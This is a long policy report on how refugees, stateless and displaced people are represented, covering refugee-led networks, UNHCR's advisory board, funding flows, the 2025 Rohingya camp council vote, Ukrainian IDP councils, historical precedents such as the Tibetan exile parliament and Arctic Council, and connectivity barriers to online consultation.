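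Refugees at large do not elect the leaders of the Global Refugee-led Network, the Asia Pacific Network of Refugees or R-SEAT. The global network grew out of a 2018 summit of refugees in Geneva and links refugee leaders and organisations across several continents. Its steering group draws on regional chapters. The Asia Pacific network does similar work in its region, and its chief executive, Najeeba Wazefadost, co-founded the global network. R-SEAT, which assessed the Geneva forums, is a staffed policy organisation that answers to its own board.

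Stateless people have fewer organisations than refugees do. UNHCR (2023) describes the Apatride Network as run by and for stateless people in the European Union. Its representative on UNHCR's advisory board, Aleksejs Ivashuk, was born in Latvia and moved to the United States as a child. United Stateless is a national organisation led by stateless people in the United States, and the Global Movement Against Statelessness connects activists and their allies across countries. Even with the money to hold a general election of their leaders, these bodies could not list the voters, because nobody knows who all the stateless people are.

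### UNHCR's advisory board

In 2022, UNHCR set up a 16-member advisory board of organisations led by displaced and stateless people. The board helped shortlist candidates when UNHCR selected 70 refugee experts ahead of the 2023 Global Refugee Forum (UNHCR, *Meaningful participation of refugees and stateless people in the Global Refugee Forum*, 2023). It also led the drafting of a joint refugee statement, which other organisations could endorse online (UNHCR, *Organizations led by displaced and stateless persons*, 2023). An organisation that endorses such a statement agrees with its text, but doesn't authorise the drafters to speak for it on anything else.

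An early UNHCR note said its advisory board would "act as a representative body" for organisations led by displaced and stateless people. But the current terms of reference, UNHCR's *Advisory Board of Organizations led by Forcibly Displaced and Stateless Persons* (2026), say that the board does not represent all displaced and stateless people. The board can have up to 18 member organisations, which serve two-year terms and no more than two in a row. Displaced or stateless people must make up at least half of each organisation's leadership. UNHCR vets every member organisation, which then picks its own representative.

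Some of the entry conditions exclude the people with least access to other forums. A member organisation must be legally registered in the country where it works, and refugee groups in Bangladesh cannot register. Its representative must speak working English, and the organisation must give at least 75 hours a year. But if a local organisation's representative resettles abroad, the organisation has 30 days to name a replacement, which should keep the board from filling up with people who left the camps long ago.

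UNHCR promises to report regularly to the board on how it used its advice, and members are expected to consult their own networks. But UNHCR can end an organisation's membership and can change the terms after consulting the members. The board's papers are normally confidential, so a refugee in Kakuma would have trouble finding out what a member had argued for on her behalf.

### What researchers found in Uganda and Kenya

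*The Global Governed?* (2020), by Pincock, Betts and Easton-Calabria, is the best-known research on these organisations. It examines how refugees organise help for each other and how aid agencies treat them when they do. The fieldwork took place in Kampala and the Nakivale settlement in southern Uganda, and in Nairobi and the Kakuma camp in Kenya. It concentrated on Congolese, Somali and South Sudanese communities.

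A companion article on Kampala, *The Rhetoric and Reality of Localisation* (2020), describes the method. The researchers interviewed 25 leaders repeatedly, attended about 15 networking meetings, held two focus groups and watched the organisations at work. They also interviewed staff at UNHCR and at InterAid, a Ugandan charity that was the only partner UNHCR paid to deliver services in the city. The fieldwork in the two countries took 15 months.

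They found more than 30 registered refugee-led organisations in Kampala that provided substantial help, such as emergency aid, schooling and health care. None was an implementing partner of UNHCR. Refugees can register an organisation in Kampala, so the reason agencies often give for not funding refugee groups, that they aren't registered, didn't apply. The researchers blamed the lack of a clear global policy, which left local officials free to decide whether to work with refugees. A few organisations grew anyway by building networks of supporters abroad.

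The article also cites a survey in which nearly 90 per cent of refugees in Kampala said they would turn to their own communities in an emergency. This is good evidence of whom refugees rely on, but weaker evidence of whom they would choose to represent them. A woman may trust a neighbour's group to find her a doctor and still disagree with its leader about most other things.

Pincock and colleagues located organisations through leaders they already knew, so they probably missed groups with fewer contacts. They also interviewed only one local organisation not run by refugees, so they cannot rule out that UNHCR neglected small Ugandan charities as much as refugee-led ones.

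### How little money reaches them

The most recent figures come from ODI, the think tank that evaluated UNHCR's consultations. In *How to finance refugee leadership*, Sturridge, Girling-Morris and colleagues (2025) traced $49 million that reached refugee-led organisations in 2024, up from $22.3 million in 2022. UN refugee response plans received $4.7 billion in 2024, almost a hundred times as much. The average grant was $35,000 for refugee-led organisations, $88,000 for local and national organisations and $320,000 for UN agencies.

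A single donation accounts for $12 million of the rise since 2022, and some of the rise comes from wider coverage, because the researchers had data from 45 sources instead of 34. Funding from the sources covered in both years grew by just under $5 million. The totals are also incomplete. Only 29 of the 82 funders and intermediaries that received the survey returned full data, though the researchers found data for 16 more in public databases.

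According to ODI, 83 per cent of the money in 2022 passed through at least one intermediary, such as a pooled fund or an international charity. Intermediaries handled a total of $28.6 million in 2024, which leaves about $20 million that went directly. If that $20 million included the $12 million donation, the rest of the direct funding came to only about $8 million worldwide.

All this was before the funding cuts of 2025. Sturridge and colleagues report that some organisations in Uganda lost up to 80 per cent of their funding overnight and that 60 per cent of Venezuelan organisations had reportedly closed. Others cut their travel budgets for international meetings. Organisations that can still afford to send someone to Geneva are therefore even less typical than before.

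### Who gets to lead

Critics say that the leaders who reach international meetings are disproportionately educated, English-speaking, male or already resettled. Nobody has properly counted these leaders, but research in East Africa supports part of the criticism. For *The Politics and Processes of Refugee Leadership*, Kalyango, Zigashane and colleagues (2025) spoke to 91 people in Kampala, Nakivale, Nairobi and Kakuma. They found that gender, age, ethnicity, language, legal status and living in a city or a camp all affected who was recognised as a legitimate leader. The study has a similar bias, because it recruited people already involved in leadership and held most of its focus groups in English.

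Some refugees also criticise refugee-led organisations. In Nairobi, participants argued over whether the government should register and regulate all of them. Supporters complained of "briefcase organisations", which exist mostly on paper and attract donors' money without serving anyone. Opponents feared that the authorities would use registration to restrict the organisations' work. Both worries are reasonable, and a register kept by refugee organisations themselves might deal with briefcase organisations without helping the authorities restrict the others.

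Another criticism is that donors shape what these organisations say. Donors clearly have the means to do so. In 2022, 84 per cent of the money that passed through intermediaries went through just three of them, so an organisation that annoyed one had few others to approach. It is harder to show that anyone changed their position as a result. A leader who depends on a technology company's foundation might well soften a complaint about that company's software, but outsiders would rarely find out.

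Refugee leaders have three good replies. The first is that donors seldom pay for the meetings, translation and elections an organisation needs to represent people properly. One South American organisation told ODI that no donor covered the cost of its external audits. Without money for audits, an organisation is unlikely to be able to fund a ballot across several camps.

Refugee-led organisations can also point out that other civil society groups rarely meet the standard demanded of refugees. Nobody elected Human Rights Watch or Lighthouse Reports, and officials don't usually ask them for a mandate before reading their findings. This is a fair objection to a double standard, but it doesn't cover claims about what "refugees want". Human Rights Watch relies on evidence for its credibility, whereas an organisation that makes such a claim is describing other people's opinions and ought to be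 able to say how many of them it asked.

The third reply is that experience is worth hearing even without a mandate. Agook, Arou and colleagues (2025), refugee leaders in Uganda, argue in *Filling the gap or taking the lead?* that their organisations reach people sooner, cost less and have earned more trust than international programmes. Someone who has been through an asylum interview can tell a ministry which questions confuse people, regardless of who chose her. She would need refugees' authorisation only if the ministry wanted to say that they had agreed to its plan.

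### The Rohingya vote of 2025

Refugees in the camps of Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh voted in July and August 2025 for a leadership council, which calls itself the United Council of Rohang. UN agencies and their partners had supported earlier elections to camp committees, which stopped in 2020, according to UNHCR (2025), although *Refugees hope for path home* (2025), an AFP report in The Star, calls the 2025 elections the first since the influx of 2017.

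Most refugees had no vote. Rohingya Khobor reported that the organisers planned for some 3,500 representatives, nominated by their communities, to elect 500 councillors in eight zones. A central committee of 30 to 40 councillors would then serve for three years. AFP reported that more than 3,000 people voted, which would be about 86 per cent of those invited. Those invited made up about one in 300 of the camps' residents, or one in 150 adults if half the residents were adults.

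Dhaka Tribune's *The Rohingya camp elections* (2025), a hostile opinion piece by the journalist Shafiur Rahman, describes two sessions. In Camp 1 West, staff checked 798 people against a list before letting them in. These people were both the voters and the candidates. Each group, such as teachers or imams, tried to agree on its nominees and held a secret ballot only if that failed. In Camp 26, officials sat in the room while armed police and intelligence officers stood at the door, and several names appeared to have been chosen in advance. In the Teknaf area, 17 of about 150 voters were women.

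The government had approved the vote and described its officials as observers, but just before polling, officials disqualified one of the most prominent campaigners, saying he was a new arrival. Refugees in the older registered camps refused to take part, and there was no vote on Bhasan Char, an island where Bangladesh has also settled Rohingya. Thomas Kean of the International Crisis Group told AFP that the authorities appeared to have closely controlled the process. Bangladesh's national security adviser linked the vote to a UN conference that September, saying that the Rohingya were not UN members and someone had to take their voice there.

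The vote produced five presidents, four men and one woman, who take turns in office for six months each. UNHCR said that the process had not been inclusive and that no UN agency was involved. In its annual report for 2025, UNHCR wrote that refugees could not elect their leaders that year, so it apparently did not count the vote as an election. The presidents did not attend a large government conference on the Rohingya that August, although more than 100 other Rohingya did.

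Even so, the council may be useful. An AFP reporter saw more than a dozen people waiting outside its office with complaints, some about torture and others about lost gold. Rohingya leaders also have strong reasons to want official permission, since a council that defied the authorities might not have lasted long enough to hear complaints. Many of their organisations had to close after a big rally in 2019, and in 2021 gunmen murdered Mohib Ullah, the best-known organiser in the camps.

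### Councils of displaced people in Ukraine

Displaced Ukrainians are citizens in their own country, and their government has invited them into local decisions. The first councils on displacement started in three cities in 2020, but few of their members were displaced. According to Transparency International Ukraine, Zaporizhzhia's council had one displaced member out of 19 and Kharkiv's had four out of 35, and in several cities the mayor chaired the council. A model regulation of August 2023 recommended 18 members, made up of nine displaced people, six local officials and three people from civil society. The members elect one of the nine displaced people as chair.

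More than 800 councils existed by April 2025. REACH's *Capacities and Challenges of IDP Councils* (2025) reports a telephone survey of the heads or deputy heads of 431 of them. Displaced people made up 48 per cent of members on average, slightly below the recommended half, and 41 per cent in the west of the country. Women made up 76 per cent of members and 69 per cent of heads, so the complaint about male leaders does not apply here. All the posts are unpaid, and more than half of respondents named this as a barrier to taking part.

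The head of the local administration creates each of these councils by decree, according to the Global Protection Cluster, and local authorities decide how to select the members. Displaced people at large do not elect the councils, so there is no turnout to report. Since June 2026, displaced people have been able to initiate a council themselves, according to SUD.UA's *The government allowed IDPs to initiate the creation of special IDP councils* (2026).

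The councils' influence varies widely. Local leaders are supposed to review the councils' recommendations but often ignore them, and 55 per cent of councils made no recommendations at all in 2024. Most spent more time helping people directly than monitoring policy. Yet 92 per cent of respondents thought their council was at least partly on the right track, though they were judging their own work. REACH did the research with the foundation that had piloted the councils and helped to write the regulation. REACH also thinks active councils were probably over-represented, so the true share that made no recommendations may be higher than 55 per cent.

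REACH also found some evidence of outside influence. The councils depend on charities because they have no legal personality and so cannot hold money. Charity staff who sit on a council sometimes steer it towards their own projects. This is the clearest sign in this research that funders can shape what displaced people's representatives work on.

### Three bodies and one question

An AI company might be revising its rule for how its assistant answers when asked whether a Rohingya woman is a national of Myanmar. It could consult the council in Cox's Bazar, the Global Refugee-led Network or UNHCR's advisory board.

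| | Rohingya camp council | Global Refugee-led Network | UNHCR's advisory board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | About 3,500 invited voters, with the government's permission | Participating organisations and regional chapters | UNHCR, though each member organisation picks its representative |
| Coverage | Most of the Cox's Bazar camps, with few women voting | Several continents, but mainly refugees with links to an organisation | Up to 18 organisations, balanced between refugees, internally displaced and stateless people |
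| Accountability | A three-year term, and dependence on official approval | Participants can object or leave, and donors can stop paying | UNHCR can remove a member, and organisations can replace their representatives |

The council's claim to speak for people in the camps is weak, but it is the best any group has, and its members could ask their neighbours about the draft rule within days. But Bangladesh officially calls the Rohingya "Myanmar nationals" and wants them to go back. If the council said the assistant should call the woman a national of Myanmar, the company could not easily tell whether this was the residents' own claim to citizenship or a position that suited Bangladesh.

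The network is less exposed to the Bangladeshi government. It could also warn the company that a rule written for the Rohingya might misdescribe a Syrian refugee, who has a nationality but no protection. Nobody in the camps elects it, though, and the people who answered might never have lived in a camp. The advisory board is the most likely of the three to include a stateless-led organisation from another country, which might notice if the rule treated every stateless person as a refugee. But the board's job is to advise UNHCR, so the company would probably have to approach the member organisations separately.

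A vote open to every adult in the camps, with a secret ballot and independent observers, would make the council much better authorised than the other two bodies. The council would still have no authority over how the assistant describes a stateless family in Côte d'Ivoire. The company would do best to ask all three bodies for advice, find out whom each had consulted before replying, and publish those details with the advice. It could then say which people had influenced the rule, but not that stateless people had approved it.

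## How have people without a territory been represented before?

No organisation has a mandate from stateless people in general. But some groups without a state, or with little influence in the states where they live, have won an elected parliament, a place at the UN or a vote on a board. These arrangements differ in who chooses the representatives, what they may do, who recognises them and who can end the arrangement.

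### The Tibetan Parliament-in-Exile

The Dalai Lama fled Tibet in 1959, re-established his government in India and set up a parliament a year later. Many Tibetans in South Asia are stateless, so elections to this parliament are probably the closest precedent for stateless people holding a vote.

Exiles elect all 45 members for five years. International Campaign for Tibet's *Tibetan Democracy and the Central Tibetan Administration in a Changing Global* (2026), from an advocacy group, explains how the seats are divided:

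| Seats | What they represent | Who votes for them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Three traditional provinces, ten seats each | Tibetans in India, Nepal and Bhutan, by province of origin |
| 10 | Four Buddhist traditions and the Bon religion, two seats each | Clergy of each tradition |
| 2 | Europe | Tibetans living there |
| 2 | The Americas | Tibetans living there |
| 1 | Australasia and the rest of Asia | Tibetans living there |

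In elections for the Tibetan parliament-in-exile, a monk in Dharamsala can vote for 12 members and a nurse in Zurich for two. Constituencies also vary greatly in size. In 2026, one winner received 95 votes and another received 17,776.

The 2026 Tibetan exile election had two rounds, with 309 polling stations across 27 countries, according to the Office of Tibet's *Election Commission Declares Elected Members of 18th Tibetan Parliament in Exile* (2026). Of 91,073 registered voters, 56 per cent voted in February and 46 per cent in April. The International Campaign for Tibet thinks interest fell because the Sikyong, the political leader, had already won outright in the first round. The Asian Network for Free Elections (ANFREL, 2026), which sent observers in coordination with the International Campaign for Tibet, concluded that the vote showed a strong commitment to democracy despite the constraints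 of being stateless and dispersed.

The Tibetan Parliament-in-Exile makes laws for the exile administration and elects its three senior judges. The exile charter (Tibetan Parliament-in-Exile, 2021) requires these laws to comply with those of the host countries, so the judges mostly act as arbitrators. The parliament can organise schools and settlements, but it cannot change India's rules on residence permits.

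Neither India nor the United States formally recognises the exiled Tibetan administration as the representative of the Tibetan people. China calls it "nothing but a separatist political group" (The Standard, *Exiled Tibetans to elect government in vote condemned by China*, 2026). Under the administration's charter, its elected leaders can represent all Tibetans, including those in Tibet. But about 7 million Tibetans live under Chinese rule and cannot take part, so only around one in 170 of all Tibetans voted in April. The exiles can fairly reply that China would never allow Tibetans under its rule to vote.

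India could end the arrangement by withdrawing its hospitality, and other host states can obstruct it, as when police in Kathmandu seized ballot boxes during an exile election in October 2010.

Other refugees would find this model hard to copy because it started with a leader whom almost all Tibetans accepted. An older text of the charter, the Tibet Justice Center's *Charter of the Tibetans-In-Exile*, required the Dalai Lama's assent to every law and let him nominate up to three members of the exile parliament. He gave up his political power in 2011. Most refugee populations have no leader who is so widely accepted, and many have fled from each other's parties or militias.

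### The Palestinian National Council

The Palestinian National Council is the parliament of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). According to the website Jerusalem Story, all Palestinians should elect its members directly for three-year terms under the PLO's rules. In practice, factions and unions have appointed them by quota. The full Council met in 2018 for the first time since 1996, according to *Palestinian National Council (PNC)*, a profile by the European think tank ECFR. The Council then reportedly passed its legislative powers to a smaller body.

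In June 2026 President Mahmoud Abbas approved a new electoral system for the Palestinian National Council. The Palestinian Presidency's *President Abbas ratifies Palestinian National Council's electoral system* (2026) describes a council of 350 members, with 200 seats for the Palestinian territories and 150 for Palestinians abroad. The number of seats for those abroad cannot be reduced. Palestinians abroad are supposed to elect their members directly by secret ballot. Where that is impossible, an electoral college chooses the members, and failing that, the community's organisations agree on names.

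The first two members from abroad of the new Palestinian National Council (PNC) were elected in Kuwait in September. *Two Palestinian community representatives elected to new PNC in Kuwait* (2026), from the Palestinian news agency WAFA, describes an electoral college that met at the Palestinian embassy and chose them from nine candidates. The Jerusalem Post's *PLO advances PNC restructuring as Palestinian elections approach* reported that there were no plans for Palestinians in Jordan to vote directly, although Jordan has more registered Palestine refugees than any other country. It also reported that candidates had to accept the PLO as the sole legitimate representative of the Palestinian people, and that 67 seats would go to PLO factions by consensus.

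In October the PLO's leadership postponed the separate legislative elections in the Palestinian territories to September 2027. WAFA's *PLO Executive Committee approves postponement of Palestinian elections to September 2027* (2026) cites Israeli military operations and restrictions among the reasons. In November the Palestinian think tank Al-Shabaka said that voting for the Council had taken place in only a few locations and described the process as little more than a way to select predetermined candidates.

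The PLO originally gained its standing without elections. Nijmeh Ali argues in Al-Shabaka's *Palestinian Representation* that it did so by involving people in a common struggle, particularly in the refugee camps, and then through recognition by other governments. After 1994 the Palestinian Authority governed parts of the occupied territories and depended on voters there, so refugees elsewhere lost influence. A body that represents exiles may therefore neglect them once it governs a territory.

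### Observers at the United Nations

An observer at the UN General Assembly can attend its meetings and speak, but it cannot vote or stand for election to bodies such as the Security Council. Member states grant observer status by resolution and could withdraw it in the same way. Unlike a new UN member, an observer does not need the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the Council's five permanent members can veto.

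In 1974 Arab governments recognised the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as the Palestinians' sole legitimate representative. That November the UN General Assembly made the PLO an observer, by 95 votes to 17 with 19 abstentions. In November 2012 the Assembly voted by 138 to 9, with 41 abstentions, to make Palestine a "non-member observer state". Palestine still had no vote, but being called a state made it easier to join treaties, and it became a member of the International Criminal Court in 2015. Since 2024 it has been able to sit among the member states in alphabetical order and submit proposals.

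Observer status also helps when a host country refuses a visa. In 1988 the United States would not admit the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, so the UN General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva. In 2025 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and the Assembly voted to let him speak by video. If a refugee adviser from Sudan could not enter the country for the 2027 AI Dialogue in New York, probably no government would propose moving the meeting.

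Two other observers show that the Assembly does not require a territory, or even a population. The Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic order that runs hospitals and relief work, lost Malta to Napoleon in 1798. It has about 13,500 members, all citizens of ordinary states, and diplomatic relations with more than 110 countries. The Assembly admitted it as an observer in 1994. Its members elect its leader, but the pope has great power over the order. In 2022 Pope Francis dismissed its government and issued a new constitution.

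The International Committee of the Red Cross became an observer in 1990. Its governing assembly has at most 25 members, all Swiss citizens, who choose their own successors. Its authority comes from the Geneva Conventions, in which states gave it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. It has pressed governments to ban some autonomous weapons, which shows that an observer can try to influence what AI systems are allowed to do. But it is a trustee, like UNHCR, because the prisoners it visits have no part in choosing it.

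Through its observer status, an order whose 13,500 members all already had governments gained a way into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that more than a million Rohingya lacked.

A refugee organisation would struggle to become an observer at the UN General Assembly. At the end of 1994 the Assembly decided to reserve observer status for states and intergovernmental organisations. It has since made exceptions, including for the International Olympic Committee in 2009 and the International Chamber of Commerce in 2016. But a refugee organisation would need a government to propose it, and the governments voting would include some that its members had fled.

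### Indigenous peoples in the Arctic Council and at the UN

The Arctic Council's members are eight states with territory in the Arctic, including Canada, Russia and the Nordic countries. Six Indigenous organisations sit alongside them as Permanent Participants, a category the Council calls unique. Three of these organisations already had this status in an earlier environmental forum and kept it when the states created the Council in 1996, according to *The Arctic Council* (2022), a briefing from Canada's Library of Parliament. Keeping their seats was probably easier than winning new ones later would have been.

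Global Affairs Canada's *Declaration on the Establishment of the Arctic Council* (1996) sets the rules for becoming a Permanent Participant. An organisation must have a mostly Arctic Indigenous constituency and represent either one people living in several Arctic states or several peoples living in a single Arctic state. The Council decides which organisations qualify. There must always be fewer Permanent Participants than member states, which leaves room for one more. Each organisation chooses its own representatives.

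*Whose Arctic?*, an analysis by the Danish research network DDRN, says the six Indigenous organisations that are Permanent Participants in the Arctic Council represent about 500,000 of the region's 4 million people. They may address every meeting and propose projects, and the chair must consult them before the Council adopts an agenda. The states decide by consensus among themselves after "full consultation" with the Permanent Participants, who cannot formally block anything. The East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, reports that many Indigenous leaders have praised the arrangement, but that the Inuit Circumpolar Council has signalled it wants a more substantive role.

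The right to be consulted at the Arctic Council gives Indigenous organisations real standing, because states have to hear what the Saami Council says even when they dislike it. But governments can undermine that right by acting outside the meetings. In November 2012 Russia's justice ministry suspended the Russian Indigenous organisation for several months over its statutes, and a member of the ruling party became its president soon afterwards. In March 2022 the other seven states stopped attending the Arctic Council's meetings because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which left the Indigenous organisations with no meetings at which to use their guaranteed seats.

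The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues covers the whole world. The UN's Economic and Social Council, made up of 54 states, created it in 2000 and could abolish it. The Forum has 16 members, who serve for three years as independent experts. Eight are nominated by governments and elected by the Council. The Council's president appoints the other eight after consulting Indigenous organisations, which put forward candidates from seven regions. The Forum advises the Council and UN agencies but cannot make them do anything.

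Two of the Forum's practices would be useful to refugees. Indigenous organisations can register for its yearly session without going through the UN's long accreditation process for charities. The UN also has no formal definition of an Indigenous people and relies largely on self-identification, so the Forum can hear from peoples in dozens of countries without a list of their members. But its sessions are in New York, so participants from abroad still need visas.

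### The communities' seat at the Global Fund

The Global Fund pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Ten of the 20 voting seats on its board go to donor governments, companies and foundations. The other ten go to seven groups of countries that receive or could receive grants, two groups of charities, and a delegation of people living with HIV or tuberculosis or affected by malaria. That delegation had no vote when the board first met in 2002 but gained one in 2004.

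The delegation recruits its members through open calls and chooses who will sit on the board. Patients in general do not elect it, so its authorisation is about as weak as that of a refugee-led network, but it has much more power. The board controls billions of dollars, and when it votes, a decision needs two-thirds of each group of ten, which means at least seven votes. Four members of one group can therefore block a proposal, so the communities' delegation and the two charity seats need only one government to join them. The board could remove the communities' seat only by changing its own rules, presumably with the same double majority.

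The argument for such seats is older than the Fund. In 1983 a group of Americans with AIDS met in Denver and demanded a part in decisions at every level, including seats on the boards of organisations that served them. They argued that they knew what the illness and its treatment were like and would bear the results of other people's mistakes. They did not claim to be a people or ask for recognition as one.

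The single seat has to cover three diseases. People with HIV organised earlier and more effectively than people with malaria, who are often young children and usually recover within weeks. Anyone designing a seat for "displaced and stateless people" would face a similar problem, because refugees already have far more organisations at UNHCR's meetings than internally displaced people do.

### The European Roma and Travellers Forum

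Roma live in almost every European country and have no state of their own. In 2001 Finland's president, Tarja Halonen, proposed a body to represent them at European level. The European Roma and Travellers Forum began work in 2004 as an association under French law, with an office in Strasbourg. Roma organisations from many countries sent delegates. Under a partnership agreement, the Council of Europe provided most of the Forum's money and gave it access to the Council's committees.

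In the mid-2010s the Council of Europe ended this support, and the Forum soon stopped functioning. Critics had questioned whether its delegates represented ordinary Roma, which is hard to show without money for elections or travel. The Forum could not survive mainly because it depended on one institution for its access and funding, and had no treaty right to either. In 2017 the Council helped found a Roma institute in Berlin, but the institute works on arts and culture and does not represent Roma politically.

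The Permanent Participants also depend on states, but the Arctic Council's founding declaration names three of these groups, and the Council must consult all of them when it makes decisions. The Roma forum had an agreement that its partner could leave. A company that set up and funded a refugee council on AI could close it just as easily if the council's advice became inconvenient.

### Which models suit people from many countries?

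Most of these bodies represent a people with a common history and a claim to a place. Tibetans disagree about whether to seek independence or autonomy, but both sides want it for Tibet. Refugees and stateless people have no common homeland. A Venezuelan in Bogotá, a Rohingya woman in Kutupalong and a stateless farmer in Côte d'Ivoire share no language, and they want different things from different governments.

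If the 120.7 million people who are displaced, stateless or both elected a world parliament with 100 seats, divided among groups by population, internally displaced people would hold about 57 seats and stateless people about four. Displaced Ukrainians, whose government already speaks for them abroad, would hold about seven. The parliament would have hardly anything to legislate about, and electing it would require a register of stateless people, which nobody has, and permission to open polling stations in countries such as Bangladesh.

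The other models vary in how much they depend on a common identity:

| Model | What the people represented have in common | Use for displaced and stateless people from many countries |
|---|---|---|
| Exile parliament | A nation and a homeland | Poor, though it could work for one people |
| UN observer | A nation (Palestine), or nothing in the case of the Red Cross | Mainly as a trustee |
| Permanent Participants | Membership of an Arctic Indigenous people | The entry rule would not fit, but the duty to consult would |
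| Permanent Forum | A broad identity that people claim for themselves | Fair, if enough people wanted to claim it |
| Roma forum | A loosely shared identity across many countries | Fair, but only with secure funding |
| Global Fund delegation | Experience of a disease that the Fund deals with | Good, where one institution makes the decision |

The Permanent Forum is the strongest evidence that people from many nations can share a seat. Indigenous peoples from Siberia and the Amazon have little in common culturally, and it took them decades of meetings to build a common programme. Refugees might do the same, and the joint statements at the Geneva forums are a start. But unlike Indigenous people, who generally want to remain Indigenous, most refugees would like to stop being refugees, so their movement will find it harder to keep experienced leaders unless former refugees can stay on.

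Seats for people affected by a policy fit better because the people represented need to agree on much less. Suppose an Eritrean boy and an Afghan girl both face an age-estimation tool in Britain. They may disagree about religion, politics and whether they want to go home, but the same software error could put either of them in adult accommodation. Someone who has been through that procedure can speak about it for both of them, and it hardly matters whether each has a nationality.

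Such seats are also easier for governments to accept. When UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, the United States stopped paying its contributions, which had covered more than a fifth of the agency's budget. Recognising a people can imply support for its claim to territory or independence. But a government that refuses to recognise the Rohingya as a nation could let camp residents help run a complaints system without changing its position on who they are. It is also easier to tell who belongs to the group if the seat is tied to one decision. An asylum ministry, for example, knows who has been through its procedure, although it should not pick their representative.

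People who sit on a board as users of a service may have to set aside their larger claims. The Global Fund's delegation, for example, can argue about the price of medicines but has no vote on its members' citizenship. Arendt noticed that refugees after the war preferred to demand their rights as Poles or Jews. A Rohingya representative might reasonably refuse to attend as a "camp resident" if she thought it weakened her people's claim to belong in Myanmar.

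A seat for affected people also works badly when the decision is about nationhood itself. A company's rule on how its assistant describes disputed nationality affects Tibetans, Palestinians and Rohingya, but a Tibetan could not say on a Palestinian's behalf which description is right. The company would learn more from separate national bodies, such as the Rohingya camp council. If the rule were instead about when the assistant should give legal advice on an asylum claim, the company would do better to ask people who have claimed asylum.

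## What keeps displaced people out of online consultation?

A company that wants views on its AI rules from people who have claimed asylum will probably ask online, because that is cheap. To answer, a refugee needs a mobile signal, a device, money for data, a SIM card, often an account that passes an identity check, a language the system can handle, and enough safety to say what she thinks. She needs all of these at once, so even if each requirement excludes only a moderate share of people, few may be left.

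### Signal, phones and data

Refugees used to have much less access to phones than other people. A 2016 UNHCR report, as summarised by The Communication Initiative, found that refugees were only half as likely as the general population to own a phone that could go online, and that 29 per cent of refugee households had no phone at all.

Two recent surveys in Africa had different results. *Access and barriers to connectivity and digital work for refugees* (Reid, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,988 people in Rwanda's five camps, the capital Kigali and neighbouring communities. UNHCR's *Access and barriers to digital connectivity for refugees and host communities* (2025) covers 2,407 refugees in 15 Ethiopian camps and settlements, and 520 of their neighbours. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, was a partner in both.

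| | Refugees, Rwanda (2025) | Hosts, Rwanda (2025) | Refugees, Ethiopia (2025) | Hosts, Ethiopia (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own a smartphone | 58% | 56% | 50% | 47% |
| Use the internet | 75% | 65% | 54% | 53% |
| Use it as much as they would like | 18% | 24% | 13% | 21% |

Refugees in these places were at least as likely as their neighbours to own a smartphone and go online, but less likely to use the internet as much as they wanted. In Rwanda, 31 per cent of refugees said the cost of data was an obstacle, compared with 22 per cent of their neighbours. Many of the neighbours are poor too, so the comparison sets a modest standard. Worldwide, 74 per cent of people were online in 2025, according to ITU (2025).

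Mobile signal varies from camp to camp. ITU reports that 77 per cent of displaced people in Rwanda had mobile coverage at home in 2025, although 4G networks reach 98 per cent of the country's population. Download speeds averaged 22 megabits per second in the camps and 27 nationally. Even the slowest camp, Mahama, had 11, which is more than enough for a written questionnaire. In Ethiopia, UNHCR judged that three of the 15 sites had little or no internet access. Only 35 per cent of the refugees there could charge a phone at home, and many paid the equivalent of 7 to 35 US cents at a commercial charging point.

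Phone access varies widely around the averages. In Rwanda, 27 per cent of those over 50 never used a phone. In Ethiopia, people who could not read in any language were 71 per cent less likely than others to have an internet-enabled phone, and women were 23 per cent less likely than men to own a smartphone. The Ethiopian sample contained far too many people aged 25 to 49, so its figures are less certain. Neither survey was designed to cover internally displaced people or stateless people who have never moved.

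In the Rwandan study, about 20 per cent of the refugees had done paid work online in the past year, compared with 12 per cent of their hosts. Most of this work was selling goods or typing in data, but it is encouraging for organisers who recruit through online panels, because people who do it already have some of the skills and payment arrangements that a panel requires. However, they are younger and more often male than other refugees, so a panel that included them would still miss most of the camp.

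### Registering a SIM card

Many governments require mobile operators to record who owns each SIM card. The customer shows an identity document to an agent, who enters the name and document number. In some countries the agent also scans a fingerprint and compares it with a national database. The operator activates the card only after these checks.

The phone number then works as a kind of identity document. Messaging apps and other online services text a code to it before they open an account, and mobile money depends on it. Some panel companies also ask for an official document before they pay anyone. Organisers have good reasons for these checks, especially now that AI agents can fill in thousands of questionnaires, but any of them may also keep out refugees without papers.

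UNHCR and GSMA examined the rules in 20 countries in late 2018 for UNHCR's *Displaced and Disconnected* (2019). In most of them, displaced people faced legal barriers to getting a SIM card, a bank account or a mobile money account in their own name. Sometimes the law did not accept refugee documents, and sometimes it did but few refugees had them.

People without the right document usually ask a friend or relative to register a SIM card for them. In Ethiopia, 62 per cent of refugees who owned a phone said in 2025 that the SIM was in their own name, compared with 69 per cent of phone owners in the host community. Women were twice as likely as men to rely on someone else's registration. Some sites had no agent who could register a card, so people walked to the nearest town or bought one on what they called "the black market". If the registered owner takes the number back or the operator cuts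 it off, the user can lose every account that relies on it.

Accepting refugee documents doesn't fully solve the problem. Rwanda accepts both UNHCR and government refugee cards, yet 7 per cent of refugees there cited a lack of documents as a barrier to owning a phone, compared with 1 per cent of their hosts. Accepting these documents also doesn't help stateless people who have never fled. They may have neither a national identity card nor a refugee card, and UNHCR may have no record of them.

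### Uganda's change of rule

Until August 2019, refugees in Uganda needed a refugee identity card to register a SIM card. UNHCR's *Enhancing Livelihoods through the Power of Mobile* (2019) reports that 7 per cent of refugees in Bidi Bidi, a large settlement in the north, had this identity card, compared with 64 per cent in Rwanda's Kiziba camp. Over two-thirds of Bidi Bidi's refugees used mobile phones anyway, according to GSMA's *The digital lives of refugees*, which reports research from 2019. A third of those with a SIM said it was registered to someone else.

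On 13 August 2019 Uganda's telecoms regulator told operators to accept refugees without an identity card if they had an attestation letter from the Office of the Prime Minister, which manages refugee affairs. UNHCR (2019) expected this to give most refugees legal access. GSMA's *Uganda* estimates that the change affected about 600,000 refugees, or some 43 per cent of those in the country. The change cost little because the government had already issued the letters.

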